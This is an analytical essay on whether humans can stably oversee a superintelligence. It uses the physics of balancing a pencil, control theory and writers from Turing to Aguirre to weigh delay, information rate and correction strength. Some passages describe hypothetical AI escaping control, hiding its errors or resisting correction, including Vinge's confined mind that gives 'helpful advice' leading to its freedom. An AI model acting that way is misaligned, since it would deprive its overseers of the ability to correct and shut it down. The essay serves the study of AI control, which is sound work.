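# Whether humans can stably oversee a far more intelligent machine: the balanced-pencil argument

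## The argument and where it comes from

The balanced-pencil argument concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations in nearly all intellectual work. Its proponents hold that nobody could keep such a machine as an obedient servant for long. They compare the arrangement to a pencil standing on its point. The pencil can balance if its weight presses straight down through the tip, but a draught tilts it a little, and gravity then increases the tilt until the pencil falls. Physicists call the balanced state an unstable equilibrium because small deviations from it grow. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium, since it rolls back when pushed up the side.

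The upright pencil stands for a superintelligence that follows the instructions and corrections of its overseer, who may be a person, group or institution. The draught stands for almost any disturbance, such as an ambiguous order, a flaw left over from training, or a change in the machine's circumstances that nobody planned for.

The balanced-pencil comparison has no established origin, but a similar idea appears in the engineering literature. Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes a message to control engineers by Edwin Chong, who attributed the risk of advanced AI to "the instability (of sorts) of controllers". Engineers ordinarily build a controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, to keep something else steady, but with advanced AI the controller itself needs steadying. Chong thought this problem was not so different, in principle, from the ones in control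 textbooks, and he found it plausible that his field could help.

### The five premises

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. People can build a superintelligence that obeys its overseer, at least at the start.
2. Small departures from obedience grow unless something corrects them.
3. The correction has to come from an overseer who is slower and less capable than the machine.
4. So, sooner or later, a departure outruns the correction.
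5. Nobody can undo the loss of control afterwards.

Premise 1 is a concession that many people who worry about AI would not make, because they expect trouble from the first day. The pencil argument is for people who think the difficulty ends once an obedient machine exists. K. Eric Drexler disputed the picture behind the premise for a different reason in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He argued that self-transforming AI agents have no natural role in the process by which AI research speeds itself up. If he is right, there may never be a single, very powerful machine for humans to keep obedient.

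The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes at length, offers one mechanism for it. An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. So if a machine starts with a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants and then helps to design its successor, the distortion will probably persist, and it may drift further with each generation. But the argument requires the error to grow, not just persist. An overseer could live with a small fixed error, which would be like a marble on a flat table that stays wherever someone pushes it.

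Christiano raised the mechanism to contrast it with a corrigible machine, which accepts or actively helps with correction. Such a machine would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even where it understood them imperfectly, so errors might shrink. Corrigibility researchers study whether anyone can build a machine with this disposition. If someone can, obedience has a basin of attraction, a region of starting points from which a system moves toward a stable state, like the marble in the bowl.

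Writers have dramatised premise 3 most often. Vernor Vinge describes a confined thinker who outpaces its keepers, and Anthony Aguirre describes a chief executive who lives far more slowly than the company. The premise's weak spot is the phrase "has to", because an overseer with trustworthy machine assistants is less slow and less limited than one working alone. It is an open question whether such assistants are available and trustworthy.

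Premise 4 is nearly a conclusion. It follows from the growth of small departures and the overseer's slowness, but only if new departures keep arriving and the overseer's chance of missing one does not fall quickly enough to compensate.

The pencil analogy does not support premise 5, that a loss of control would be permanent, because anyone can pick up a fallen pencil and try again. Support for the premise usually comes from the separate idea that a machine which had escaped correction would act to stay that way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes the premise to a school of thought which holds that if a superintelligence is switched on before alignment is solved, nobody could ever regain control of it or change its goals. This claim does not cover a machine that had escaped control but still had good goals, which might hand control back.

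A related argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a disturbance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the expectation that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. People will therefore deliberately hand most decisions to them, and the systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody handed over. Once machines make most decisions, humans lose control of the future, and the future then goes badly by human values. The five premises above have no counterpart to this last step. They end with the loss of control, and the claim that this loss would be a disaster needs a separate argument.

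### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines dates from the early years of electronic computers. Alan Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave to a panel on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected that machines, once they began to think, would soon overtake "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

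In another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing supposed that people might manage to keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but remarked that the species would feel greatly humbled all the same (reprinted in Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). He put the danger within the next thousand years. He therefore treated continued control as at least thinkable in this talk, although he expected it to end in the other. He didn't describe anything like an instability in either passage, only machines that get better while people do not.

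Readers disagree about how seriously to take Turing. Gonçalves reads the broadcasts as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to protect their position. On this reading, Turing really believed in his machines and hoped they would spread power more widely. He could have predicted the loss of control without much regretting it, which makes him an awkward source for people who cite him as a prophet of doom.

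Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated the worry concisely in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper, published in *Science*, grew out of a speech he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he too began with Butler, noting that the old prediction of machine rule had not come true and then explaining why he thought the case had changed. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was a clever Greek slave who must often have governed his duller Roman master in practice.

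That sentence describes a trade-off between two qualities, with no change over time, and such a trade-off can be stable. For example, an owner might settle for a fairly clever and fairly obedient slave and keep him for forty years. The paper's point about speed is closer to the balanced-pencil argument. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but understanding it may take them so much longer than the machine takes to act that their criticism comes too late to matter. He added that automatic programming hides from the designer many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Together these points come close to premise 3, with a hint of premise 5.

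By 1964 Wiener had softened his position, or at least shifted it. In a passage on "mechanical slaves" from that year's *God and Golem, Inc.*, discussed in The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that the machines may help us, but only while making "supreme demands" on human honesty and intelligence. He rejected the hope that they would let people stop thinking. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand and blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness". People can correct laziness, which suggests he did not think that keeping control was impossible.

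I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, made the last of these early statements in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

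People often quote the sentence for its first half. In the proviso, Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work that out for themselves. But a machine that gives honest advice on how to restrain it is already behaving as its overseers would wish, so it has to be docile before they can control it. If it later becomes less docile, the overseers may have only its earlier advice to rely on, which they will have had to take on trust.

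### The gap, and what control means

The capability gap between a superintelligence and its overseer has at least three parts: quality of thought, speed, and number of copies. AI Impacts lists low cost instead of copies, which comes to much the same thing because an owner can run many copies of a cheap mind. If the machine thinks better than the overseer, the overseer may read a plan and fail to see what is wrong with it. If the machine is faster, the overseer might see the flaw, but too late. With enough copies at work, nobody reviews most of the plans. A machine can be too fast or too numerous to oversee without being exceptionally intelligent. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, observed that nobody could meaningfully oversee an autonomous system running at fifty times human speed, or fifty such systems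 in parallel.

Drexler argued in his report that the standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, which engineers can separate. A system might perform a task superbly without learning anything while doing so. Drexler thought this distinction was crucial for control. It bears on the balanced-pencil argument because a system that stays as its makers left it has fewer ways to drift than one that keeps changing.

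The argument also depends on a distinction between control and alignment. Control is the overseer's ability to understand, redirect, limit, overrule and shut down the machine, whatever its goals. Alignment means that the machine's own goals are the ones its overseers intend. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, notes that writers often treat the two as a single problem and recommends keeping them apart. Aguirre's examples show that either can exist without the other. Parents are mostly aligned with their small children, whom they try hard to keep safe, but the children do not control them. An employee who follows the chief executive's orders while disagreeing with nearly everything the chief executive stands for is under control but not aligned.

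*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes two strategies engineers have for controlling such a machine, both taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by restricting its sensors and its means of acting. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that would not lead it to do harm. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is temporary at best.

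The pencil argument is about control rather than alignment. Its defenders sometimes move from "the machine no longer obeys" to "the machine is now our enemy", but the first doesn't imply the second, since a machine that people can't control might still care about them. Aguirre thinks control of a true superintelligence is out of reach, so people will probably need alignment to survive. Geoffrey Hinton similarly hopes for a machine that cares about people, and gives the example of a baby's influence over its mother. But a machine's goals can drift too, and premise 2 applies about as well to a caring machine as to a servile one.

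Some researchers think the usual notion of control is too narrow. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that much of the literature discusses loss of control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humanity could keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling any AI system. It could also lose that control through simple disruption, even if no machine gained control of anything. They also argue that control comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so a government may keep it while a town loses it. The pencil analogy fits this account poorly because a pencil is either up or down. If control can be lost by degrees, there may be a wide range between the first loss and total loss, and people might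 notice the first loss.

### Stable for how long?

"Stable" can mean that the arrangement lasts for the length of a project, as when a laboratory has a superintelligence design a fusion reactor and then switches the machine off. It can also mean that the arrangement lasts through a transition of some years, until people have better methods or have settled on another arrangement, or that it lasts forever. Yampolskiy collects many definitions of the control problem. One concerns how people can maintain sufficient control "indefinitely" over entities more intelligent than they are. Another concerns only the ability to retain or regain control of a situation, so solving that problem might not solve the first.

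Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of permanently losing control is 1 per cent every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The arrangement then has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving five years, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. It would probably last through a short transition but would almost certainly fail as a permanent settlement. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the risks add up to about 2 per cent, and the arrangement has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Control is therefore certain to be lost "sooner or later" if the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, but not if the risk falls fast enough. A defender of premise 4 who means "for ever" has to show that overseers could not keep improving fast enough to achieve this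 against a machine that may be improving as well.

### The strong claim and the weak one

The balanced-pencil argument can refer to either of two theses. The strong one is that lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The weak one is that control is possible but takes constant effort, which has to improve as the intelligence gap widens.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the strong claim. He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they devote resources to it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He concludes that it is not, and that people can hope at best for "safer AI". But he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively, and he counts anything short of complete safety as failure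 because he thinks partial safety is not enough when extinction is possible. Few engineers would claim that even a bridge is completely safe. Perfect control could be unattainable whether the remaining risk is one in two or one in a million.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues for the same claim mathematically. To guarantee containment, a checking program would have to decide, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people. A checker that could always do this could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. The reasoning is sound for a checker that must handle every possible program, but it does not rule out verifying one particular program written with verification in mind. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, which is fully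 controllable. Unlike the balanced-pencil argument, this one does not depend on small deviations growing or on the overseer being slow.

Yampolskiy quotes a distinction drawn by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. "Impossible" may mean that someone has proved impossibility from stated axioms, or it may mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the second sense. He also warned that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Most talk of balanced pencils seems to claim impossibility in the second sense. Such a claim is not a proof, but it is some evidence when the people making it have looked hard for a way.

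The weak claim is much easier to defend, and Wiener made a version of it in 1964 when he wrote of "supreme demands." It is also more useful to argue about, because it raises answerable questions about how much effort is needed, what kind, and whether the people responsible are likely to keep it up.

### Who accepts the conclusion

Aguirre accepts the argument in the case of true superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that people could no more control such a machine than a fern could control General Motors. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that he sees no technical solution in sight that would keep humanity in control of such machines, so he wants governments to prohibit their development.

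Others share the alarm but do not accept the strong claim that people will inevitably lose control. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that people might lose control to a superintelligence or to unconstrained self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also said he strongly believes a future in which people have more agency is possible, though probably only if the whole industry leaves its default path. In the lectures that make up Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano says he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes that policy will lower that figure but considers the risk exceptionally high even so.

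Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, rejects the argument outright. It describes the escape-and-extinction scenario as a science fiction trope that no realistic understanding of the technology supports, and says advanced AI is far more likely to help against threats such as pandemics and asteroids than to become a threat itself. Someone could agree with all of that and still think human control would be temporary, since a machine might escape oversight and continue to do useful work such as making vaccines.

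The objection that AI Impacts lists against its own argument bears more directly on control. People do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than them at something, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A driver who follows a route planner still chooses the destination. But most such software has been narrow and has waited for instructions. The pencil argument concerns general machines that act on their own for long stretches, and people still have little experience with those.

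## What makes a pencil fall, and what can hold it up

For an actual pencil, the growth that premise 2 describes follows from a few lines of mechanics. Treat the pencil as a uniform rod of length L whose point does not slip, and call its tilt from the vertical θ, in radians. Gravity pulls at the middle of the rod, so its turning effect about the point is mg(L/2) sin θ, where m is the mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The rod's resistance to turning, its moment of inertia, is mL²/3. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the acceleration of the tilt. For small tilts sin θ is nearly equal to θ, which leaves

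θ'' = (3g/2L) θ

where the two dashes mean acceleration. The mass has cancelled out, so a heavy pencil falls no faster than a light one of the same length. A rod hanging from its end obeys the same equation with a minus sign on the right-hand side. The minus sign makes the hanging rod accelerate back towards the vertical, while the standing rod accelerates away from it, and faster the further it has gone.

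### Why a better start buys little time

If the rod is released from rest at a small tilt θ₀, its tilt after time t is θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(2L/3g). This soon becomes nearly equal to ½θ₀e^(t/τ), so the tilt then grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every interval τ. For an 18 cm pencil, τ is about 0.11 seconds. A pencil of that length released at a tenth of a degree reaches 30 degrees in about 0.7 seconds.

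Balancing the pencil more precisely at the start delays its fall only slightly. Starting at a hundredth of a degree from vertical instead of a tenth adds τ times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 0.25 seconds. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so a start a million times more precise delays the fall by about a second and a half. Even a perfectly balanced pencil would fall, because a draught or a tremor in the table would soon tilt it.

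If departures from obedience grow in the same way, engineers who make the initial departures ten times smaller gain 2.3 growth times. That is very little if the growth time is a day, but if it is ten years, they gain 23 years, which might be all anyone needs. How much a more obedient start helps therefore depends on the growth rate, and the pencil comparison doesn't provide that rate for a machine.

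### Holding it up with feedback

People balance broomsticks on their palms, so an unstable state can last a good while if somebody keeps correcting it. They do it by feedback: they see the stick lean and move the hand under it. The usual model of this assumes a corrective push with one part proportional to the tilt and another proportional to the speed at which the tilt is changing. Both parts act on information that is out of date by a delay T, the time that the person takes to see, decide and move. Writing a for 3g/2L, the equation becomes

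θ'' − aθ = −pθ(t − T) − dθ'(t − T)

where p and d are the strengths of the two parts of the push.

A rough calculation shows where the delay becomes fatal. For a short delay, the old tilt is approximately θ − Tθ' + ½T²θ'', and the old speed is approximately θ' − Tθ''. Putting these in and collecting terms gives

(1 + ½pT² − dT) θ'' + (d − pT) θ' + (p − a) θ = 0

The rod settles upright if all three brackets are positive. The last bracket requires p to exceed a, so that the push is stronger than gravity. The middle one requires d to exceed pT, because a push based on an old tilt tends to enlarge the swing, and the speed correction has to cancel that effect. But the first bracket limits d, because reacting strongly to an old speed also destabilizes the rod. All three conditions can hold only if ½aT² is less than 1, so T must be less than √(2/a), or √2·τ.

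*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) sets out the exact analysis, which gives the same limit. The longest manageable delay is about 0.16 seconds for the pencil and 0.40 seconds for a stick 1.2 metres long, so a person whose delay is near 0.2 seconds can balance a broomstick but not a pencil. For a delay of T, the shortest manageable rod has length ¾gT², so doubling the delay makes that rod four times as long.

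Stepan and Kollar (2000) pointed out in *Balancing with Reflex Delay* that even below the limit, a person needs practice to find the right strengths of correction, which lie within a narrow region. Pushing harder doesn't always help, because too strong a correction also topples the stick.

### Does the model fit people?

The formula fits fairly well, with discrepancies in both directions. In *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum*, Morasso, Nomura and colleagues (2019) give 32 cm as the shortest stick that even well-trained people can balance, and about 230 milliseconds as the delay of their sensory feedback. For that delay, the formula predicts a shortest stick of 39 cm. Trained people seem to do slightly better than the simplest model allows, or their delay in this task is nearer 210 milliseconds.

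Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula more directly. Their 27 volunteers used a mouse to balance a simulated stick, while the software added delays of up to 300 milliseconds. For each delay, the experimenters looked for the shortest stick that a volunteer could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. This length grew roughly with the square of the delay, as the model predicts, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27 volunteers. But every volunteer needed a longer stick than the formula predicts. Kovacs and colleagues attributed the difference to errors in judging the stick's motion and in carrying out the correction. In one of their calculations, a 10 per cent error in the strength of the push raised the shortest controllable stick from about 0.7 to 1.7 metres. The volunteers were beginners with an hour's experience, so the gap would probably narrow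 with practice.

Standing upright is like balancing a longer rod. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, volunteers stood in a robotic simulator that delayed the effect of their ankle movements. They had trouble staying up once the added delay reached 200 milliseconds. With the natural delay of 100 to 160 milliseconds, the total was 300 to 360, well below the theoretical limit of about 480 for a uniform rod 1.7 metres tall. The comparison is only approximate, because a person isn't a uniform rod.

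Delay also depends on how people gather information. The senses support one another in balancing, but a more complicated sensory system introduces a larger delay, as Stepan notes in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*. According to *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), balancing a long stick while watching a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while watching its tip. Institutions plausibly face similar problems. A second review committee may catch more errors but also delay their correction, and an overseer who watches the wrong indicator may do worse than one who has a better view of a machine that is harder to control.

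A controller with a good enough model of the stick can compensate for the delay by using old readings and its own recent pushes to predict where the stick is now. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, compared this strategy and plain delayed feedback with the movements of 31 people balancing a 90 cm stick, and delayed feedback matched the movements better. An overseer could also use prediction, but would need a good model of the machine, and a capability gap makes such a model harder to build.

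Another option is to slow the fall. *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* treats ankle stiffness as one of the things people adjust. A stiffer ankle resists the lean directly, which gives the same reflexes more time to work. The equivalent for a machine would be a limit on how fast it may act or change, which would help an overseer who can't get any faster.

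### How much information the controller needs

A controller also needs information at a minimum rate, given by the *data-rate theorem*. Suppose the controller knows the pencil's tilt to within some margin. Without new information, that margin grows at the same rate as the tilt of a falling pencil, doubling every 0.077 seconds. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best halve it. The controller therefore needs at least one bit per doubling, which is 1/(τ ln 2), or about 13 bits a second for the pencil and about 5 for a 1.2-metre stick.

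In general, the minimum rate is the sum of the growth rates of all the unstable motions, each divided by ln 2. No controller, however clever, can stabilize the system below that rate. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for systems subject to random noise. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* adds that with a noisy channel, each unstable motion needs its own reliable stream of messages, so plentiful data about one can't make up for a lack of data about another.

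The theorem assumes that the controller knows the system's equations. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) drops that assumption, and the limit then depends on how uncertain the controller is about the system as well as on how unstable the system is. (W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, makes a related demand on the range of a regulator's responses.)

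*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) reports what it presents as the first practical test of the theorem, using a laboratory pendulum corrected over a digital link. In the related *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018), two propellers held the pendulum up. The theorem required 10.56 bits a second, but the link used only 8.66. The theorem still holds because the sensor transmitted only when the controller's estimate had become too inaccurate, so the timing of each message also carried information. An alarm's silence is informative in the same way to anyone with good reason to trust the alarm.

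Thirteen bits a second is very little information, and an early 300-bit-per-second modem carried more than twenty times as much. So a person fails to balance a pencil mainly because of delay. An overseer could instead fail mainly for lack of information, if the machine changes slowly but in ways that the available reports do not capture.

### Respecting the unstable

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Gunter Stein (1989) described what it takes to hold unstable things steady, drawing much of his material from his work on aircraft controls at Honeywell. In the printed version, Stein (2003) made three claims: unstable systems are harder to control than stable ones by an amount that engineers can calculate, their controllers must never stop working, and control succeeds only within a limited range.

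The calculation uses an earlier result by the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and increases it at others. Bode's integral adds up the logarithms of these changes over all frequencies. For a stable system with feedback, the total is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies is matched by an equal increase at others. For an unstable system, the total is π times the sum of the growth rates, so the increases outweigh the reductions. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt around but can't get rid of it.

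A real controller responds reliably only up to some frequency, its available bandwidth. If it spreads the amplification that stabilising requires evenly over that range, it amplifies disturbances by a factor of e^(πr/Ω), where r is the growth rate and Ω the bandwidth. Stein put a person's bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At best, then, someone balancing the 1.2-metre stick amplifies disturbances by a factor of two or three, and someone trying to balance the pencil amplifies them by a factor of 7 to 17. Small errors of the hand would then bring the pencil down. Stein's rule of thumb is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, which is much stricter than what is needed for balancing to be possible at all.

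Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its nose diverged at a rate of 6 per second, so flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Several design teams tried to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, but none succeeded. The aircraft flew with relaxed margins and completed 374 test flights without incident. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the analysis for NASA, which had met the same difficulty with its X-59. He confirmed Stein's general insights but found that Stein had misidentified what limited the bandwidth. For instance, the X-29's structure began to flex at about 70 radians per second, whereas Stein had assumed about 40.

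The X-29 aircraft was unstable, but a computer held it steady with corrections many times a second, a job the pilot could not have taken over for long. The computer had to be fast and dependable, but not clever. Even the best electronic equipment of the time failed about once in 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, so the designers installed three digital channels that could outvote a faulty one. They added three simpler analogue backups because identical channels may share a design error and fail together.

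Stein's third claim, about limited range, holds because any correction has limited strength. Once gravity's pull on a leaning rod exceeds the strongest push available, the rod keeps falling whatever the controller does. A limit on how quickly the controller can change its push has a similar effect. Investigators attributed the 1989 crash of a prototype Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, to unstable oscillations in which the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

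The 1986 accident at Chernobyl shows that people can lose control of an instability even when it grows slowly. At low power the reactor was unstable because more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimated the growth rate during the final rise in power at 1.5 to 2 per second, which corresponds to a ten-foot broomstick and is slow by his standards. But the control rods moved too slowly and had too little effect, and the operators had switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could have saved the plant. Written rules forbade sustained running at such low power, but no hardware enforced them. This suggests that an overseer could be quick enough and well enough informed and still lose control because the available corrections were too weak.

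### A pencil that nobody has to watch

Feedback is only one way to keep a rod upright. If a motor shakes the pivot of a hinged rod up and down fast enough, the rod stays upright and returns to vertical after a light push, even though nothing measures or responds to its tilt. Andrew Stephenson described the effect in 1908, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained it in 1951, so it is called Kapitza's pendulum.

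It works because the shaking makes a leaning rod wobble slightly in time with the pivot. Near the top of each stroke, the pivot accelerates downwards faster than gravity, which turns the rod back towards the vertical. Near the bottom, it accelerates upwards, which turns the rod further over. These two effects would cancel if the tilt stayed constant, but the wobble makes the tilt a little larger at the top of the stroke, so the righting effect is stronger on average.

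The rod stands only if this average advantage exceeds the pull of gravity. For that, the pivot's greatest speed must be more than √(4gL/3), which is about 1.5 metres per second for the pencil. A motor that moves the pivot one centimetre either side of its middle position would reach that speed at about 25 cycles a second.

Vibration also helped people balance sticks in *Balancing with Vibration* (Milton, Ohira and colleagues, 2009). Their average balancing time roughly doubled when they stood on a vibrating platform, though the vibration did not shorten their reaction delay. The fingertip vibrated by one millimetre at 15 to 50 cycles a second, reaching a top speed of about 0.3 metres per second. That is much too slow to hold even a pencil up by Kapitza's mechanism, so the improvement must have had some other cause.

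Shaking makes the upright position of Kapitza's pendulum stable, so the rod stays up however slow the observer is. Premises 2 and 3 of the balanced-pencil argument assume instead that someone has to notice a departure and correct it in time. If training or circumstances could give obedience a similar basin of attraction, so that small departures from deference corrected themselves, a slow overseer might be enough. The rod does fall, though, if the motor shaking it stops.

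### Steady for years, and then not

A well-controlled stick recovers from small knocks but not from large ones, which makes it *metastable*. How long it stays up depends on how often a large enough knock arrives. If the yearly chance is a constant 1 per cent, as assumed earlier, the chance of losing the balance for good within a century is 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires a yearly chance of about one in 10,000.

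How hard that is depends on how quickly disturbances become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one arrives each year, their sizes follow a bell curve, and 1 per cent are too large for the system to survive. Strengthening the system to withstand disturbances 50 per cent larger cuts the risk of failure over a century from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If doubling the size of a disturbance instead makes it only four times rarer, the same improvement cuts the risk only to about 36 per cent.

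Human balancing seems closer to the less comfortable case. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* reports that for highly skilled balancers, large changes in the stick's speed are more frequent than a bell curve would predict, up to a cut-off. The balancers also make their corrections in bursts, with quiet stretches between them. A long calm spell would therefore be weak evidence that the next disturbance will be small.

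A pencil may fall without a large disturbance. Human senses have *dead zones*, ranges of tilt too small for them to register, so a person starts correcting only after the lean has grown. Milton, Stepan and Insperger, in *Sensory dead zones and time delays in neural feedback control*, found that models with both a dead zone and a delay can hold a pendulum up for a time and then drop it. In such cases, the same mechanism that kept the pendulum up causes the fall. An overseer who acts only when a machine's behavior strays past some threshold could face the same problem, and a record of successful corrections would not reveal it.

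### From the pencil to the machine

The table sets the quantities that decide the pencil's fate beside their nearest counterparts for a machine and its overseer.

| Quantity | For the 18 cm pencil | For a machine and its overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Angle from the vertical | How far the machine's conduct or goals depart from what the overseer intends |
| Growth rate | A factor of e every 0.11 seconds | How quickly an uncorrected departure leads to a larger one, if it does |
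| Delay | Must be under 0.16 seconds | Time from the start of a departure until a correction takes effect |
| Information rate | At least 13 bits a second | How much reliable and relevant information about the machine reaches the overseer |
| Disturbance | A draught or a tremor in the table | An ambiguous order, a training flaw, or new circumstances |
| Strength of correction | How far and how fast the hand can move | What the overseer can still limit, change or switch off |

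The analogy between the pencil and the machine is loose. A pencil's tilt is a single angle that anyone can see, while a machine may depart from its overseer's intentions in many respects at once, including some that nobody has thought to measure. The growth rate of a pencil's tilt also stays constant. If a machine keeps improving, the growth rate of its departures might rise, as a stick's would if someone shortened it while another person balanced it.

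The largest difference between the pencil and the machine is that the pencil has no goals. A machine with goals could hide its errors or resist correction, and overseeing it would then be harder than any problem in the mechanics of balancing a pencil. That possibility is the strongest reason for pessimism about control, and the comparison leaves it out. It also leaves out the strongest reason for hope, which is that a corrigible machine would report its own errors and help to correct them.

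It also assumes that the growth rate is positive. Physics gives the sign for a pencil, but for a machine people can only find it by watching whether small departures grow or shrink in actual systems. If they shrink by themselves, the arrangement resembles the hanging rod, and a slow overseer does no great harm. If they grow, speed matters. By the pendulum's formula, which is only a rough guide here, an overseer who needs a month to notice and fix a fault could keep a machine stable if its faults take longer than about three weeks to grow by a factor of e, but not if they grow faster.

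## Whether a slower and less capable overseer can correct in time

That month is calendar time, but the fault grows at the machine's own pace. Suppose the machine works 50 times faster than people, and its faults grow through its own work rather than through outside events. Three years is plenty of time to notice a human employee slowly going wrong, but a fault that needs three years of the machine's working time to grow by a factor of e takes only about 22 days. By the pendulum's formula, an overseer's delay can be at most about 1.4 times the growth time, or 31 days. An overseer who needs a month to respond to this machine is barely inside that limit.

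### Masters who think a million times more slowly

Drexler had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that confinement could not work. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

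At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner could work on a plan for five years while a master reads a page or two. But if a master takes a minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply.

The wait gives the prisoner time to prepare, but it is also a handicap. The prisoner can learn what the masters believe, and whether a trick is working, only from their responses, which arrive at the masters' pace. The masters can also ignore any advice they can't check. So the prisoner has an enormous advantage in preparation but a much smaller one in getting things done outside. The story also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which fast thinking alone doesn't explain.

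Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He was more interested in a strongly superhuman mind, which thinks better as well as faster. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His doubt is mildly encouraging for overseers, because if speed alone does not produce better thoughts, then people could follow a weakly superhuman machine's plan, given time. They might still fail to follow a strongly superhuman machine's plan, however long they had.

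### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 13 November 2025, Aguirre considers a well-meaning subordinate and a much smaller difference in speed. He says meaningful human control requires that people can understand what the machine is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

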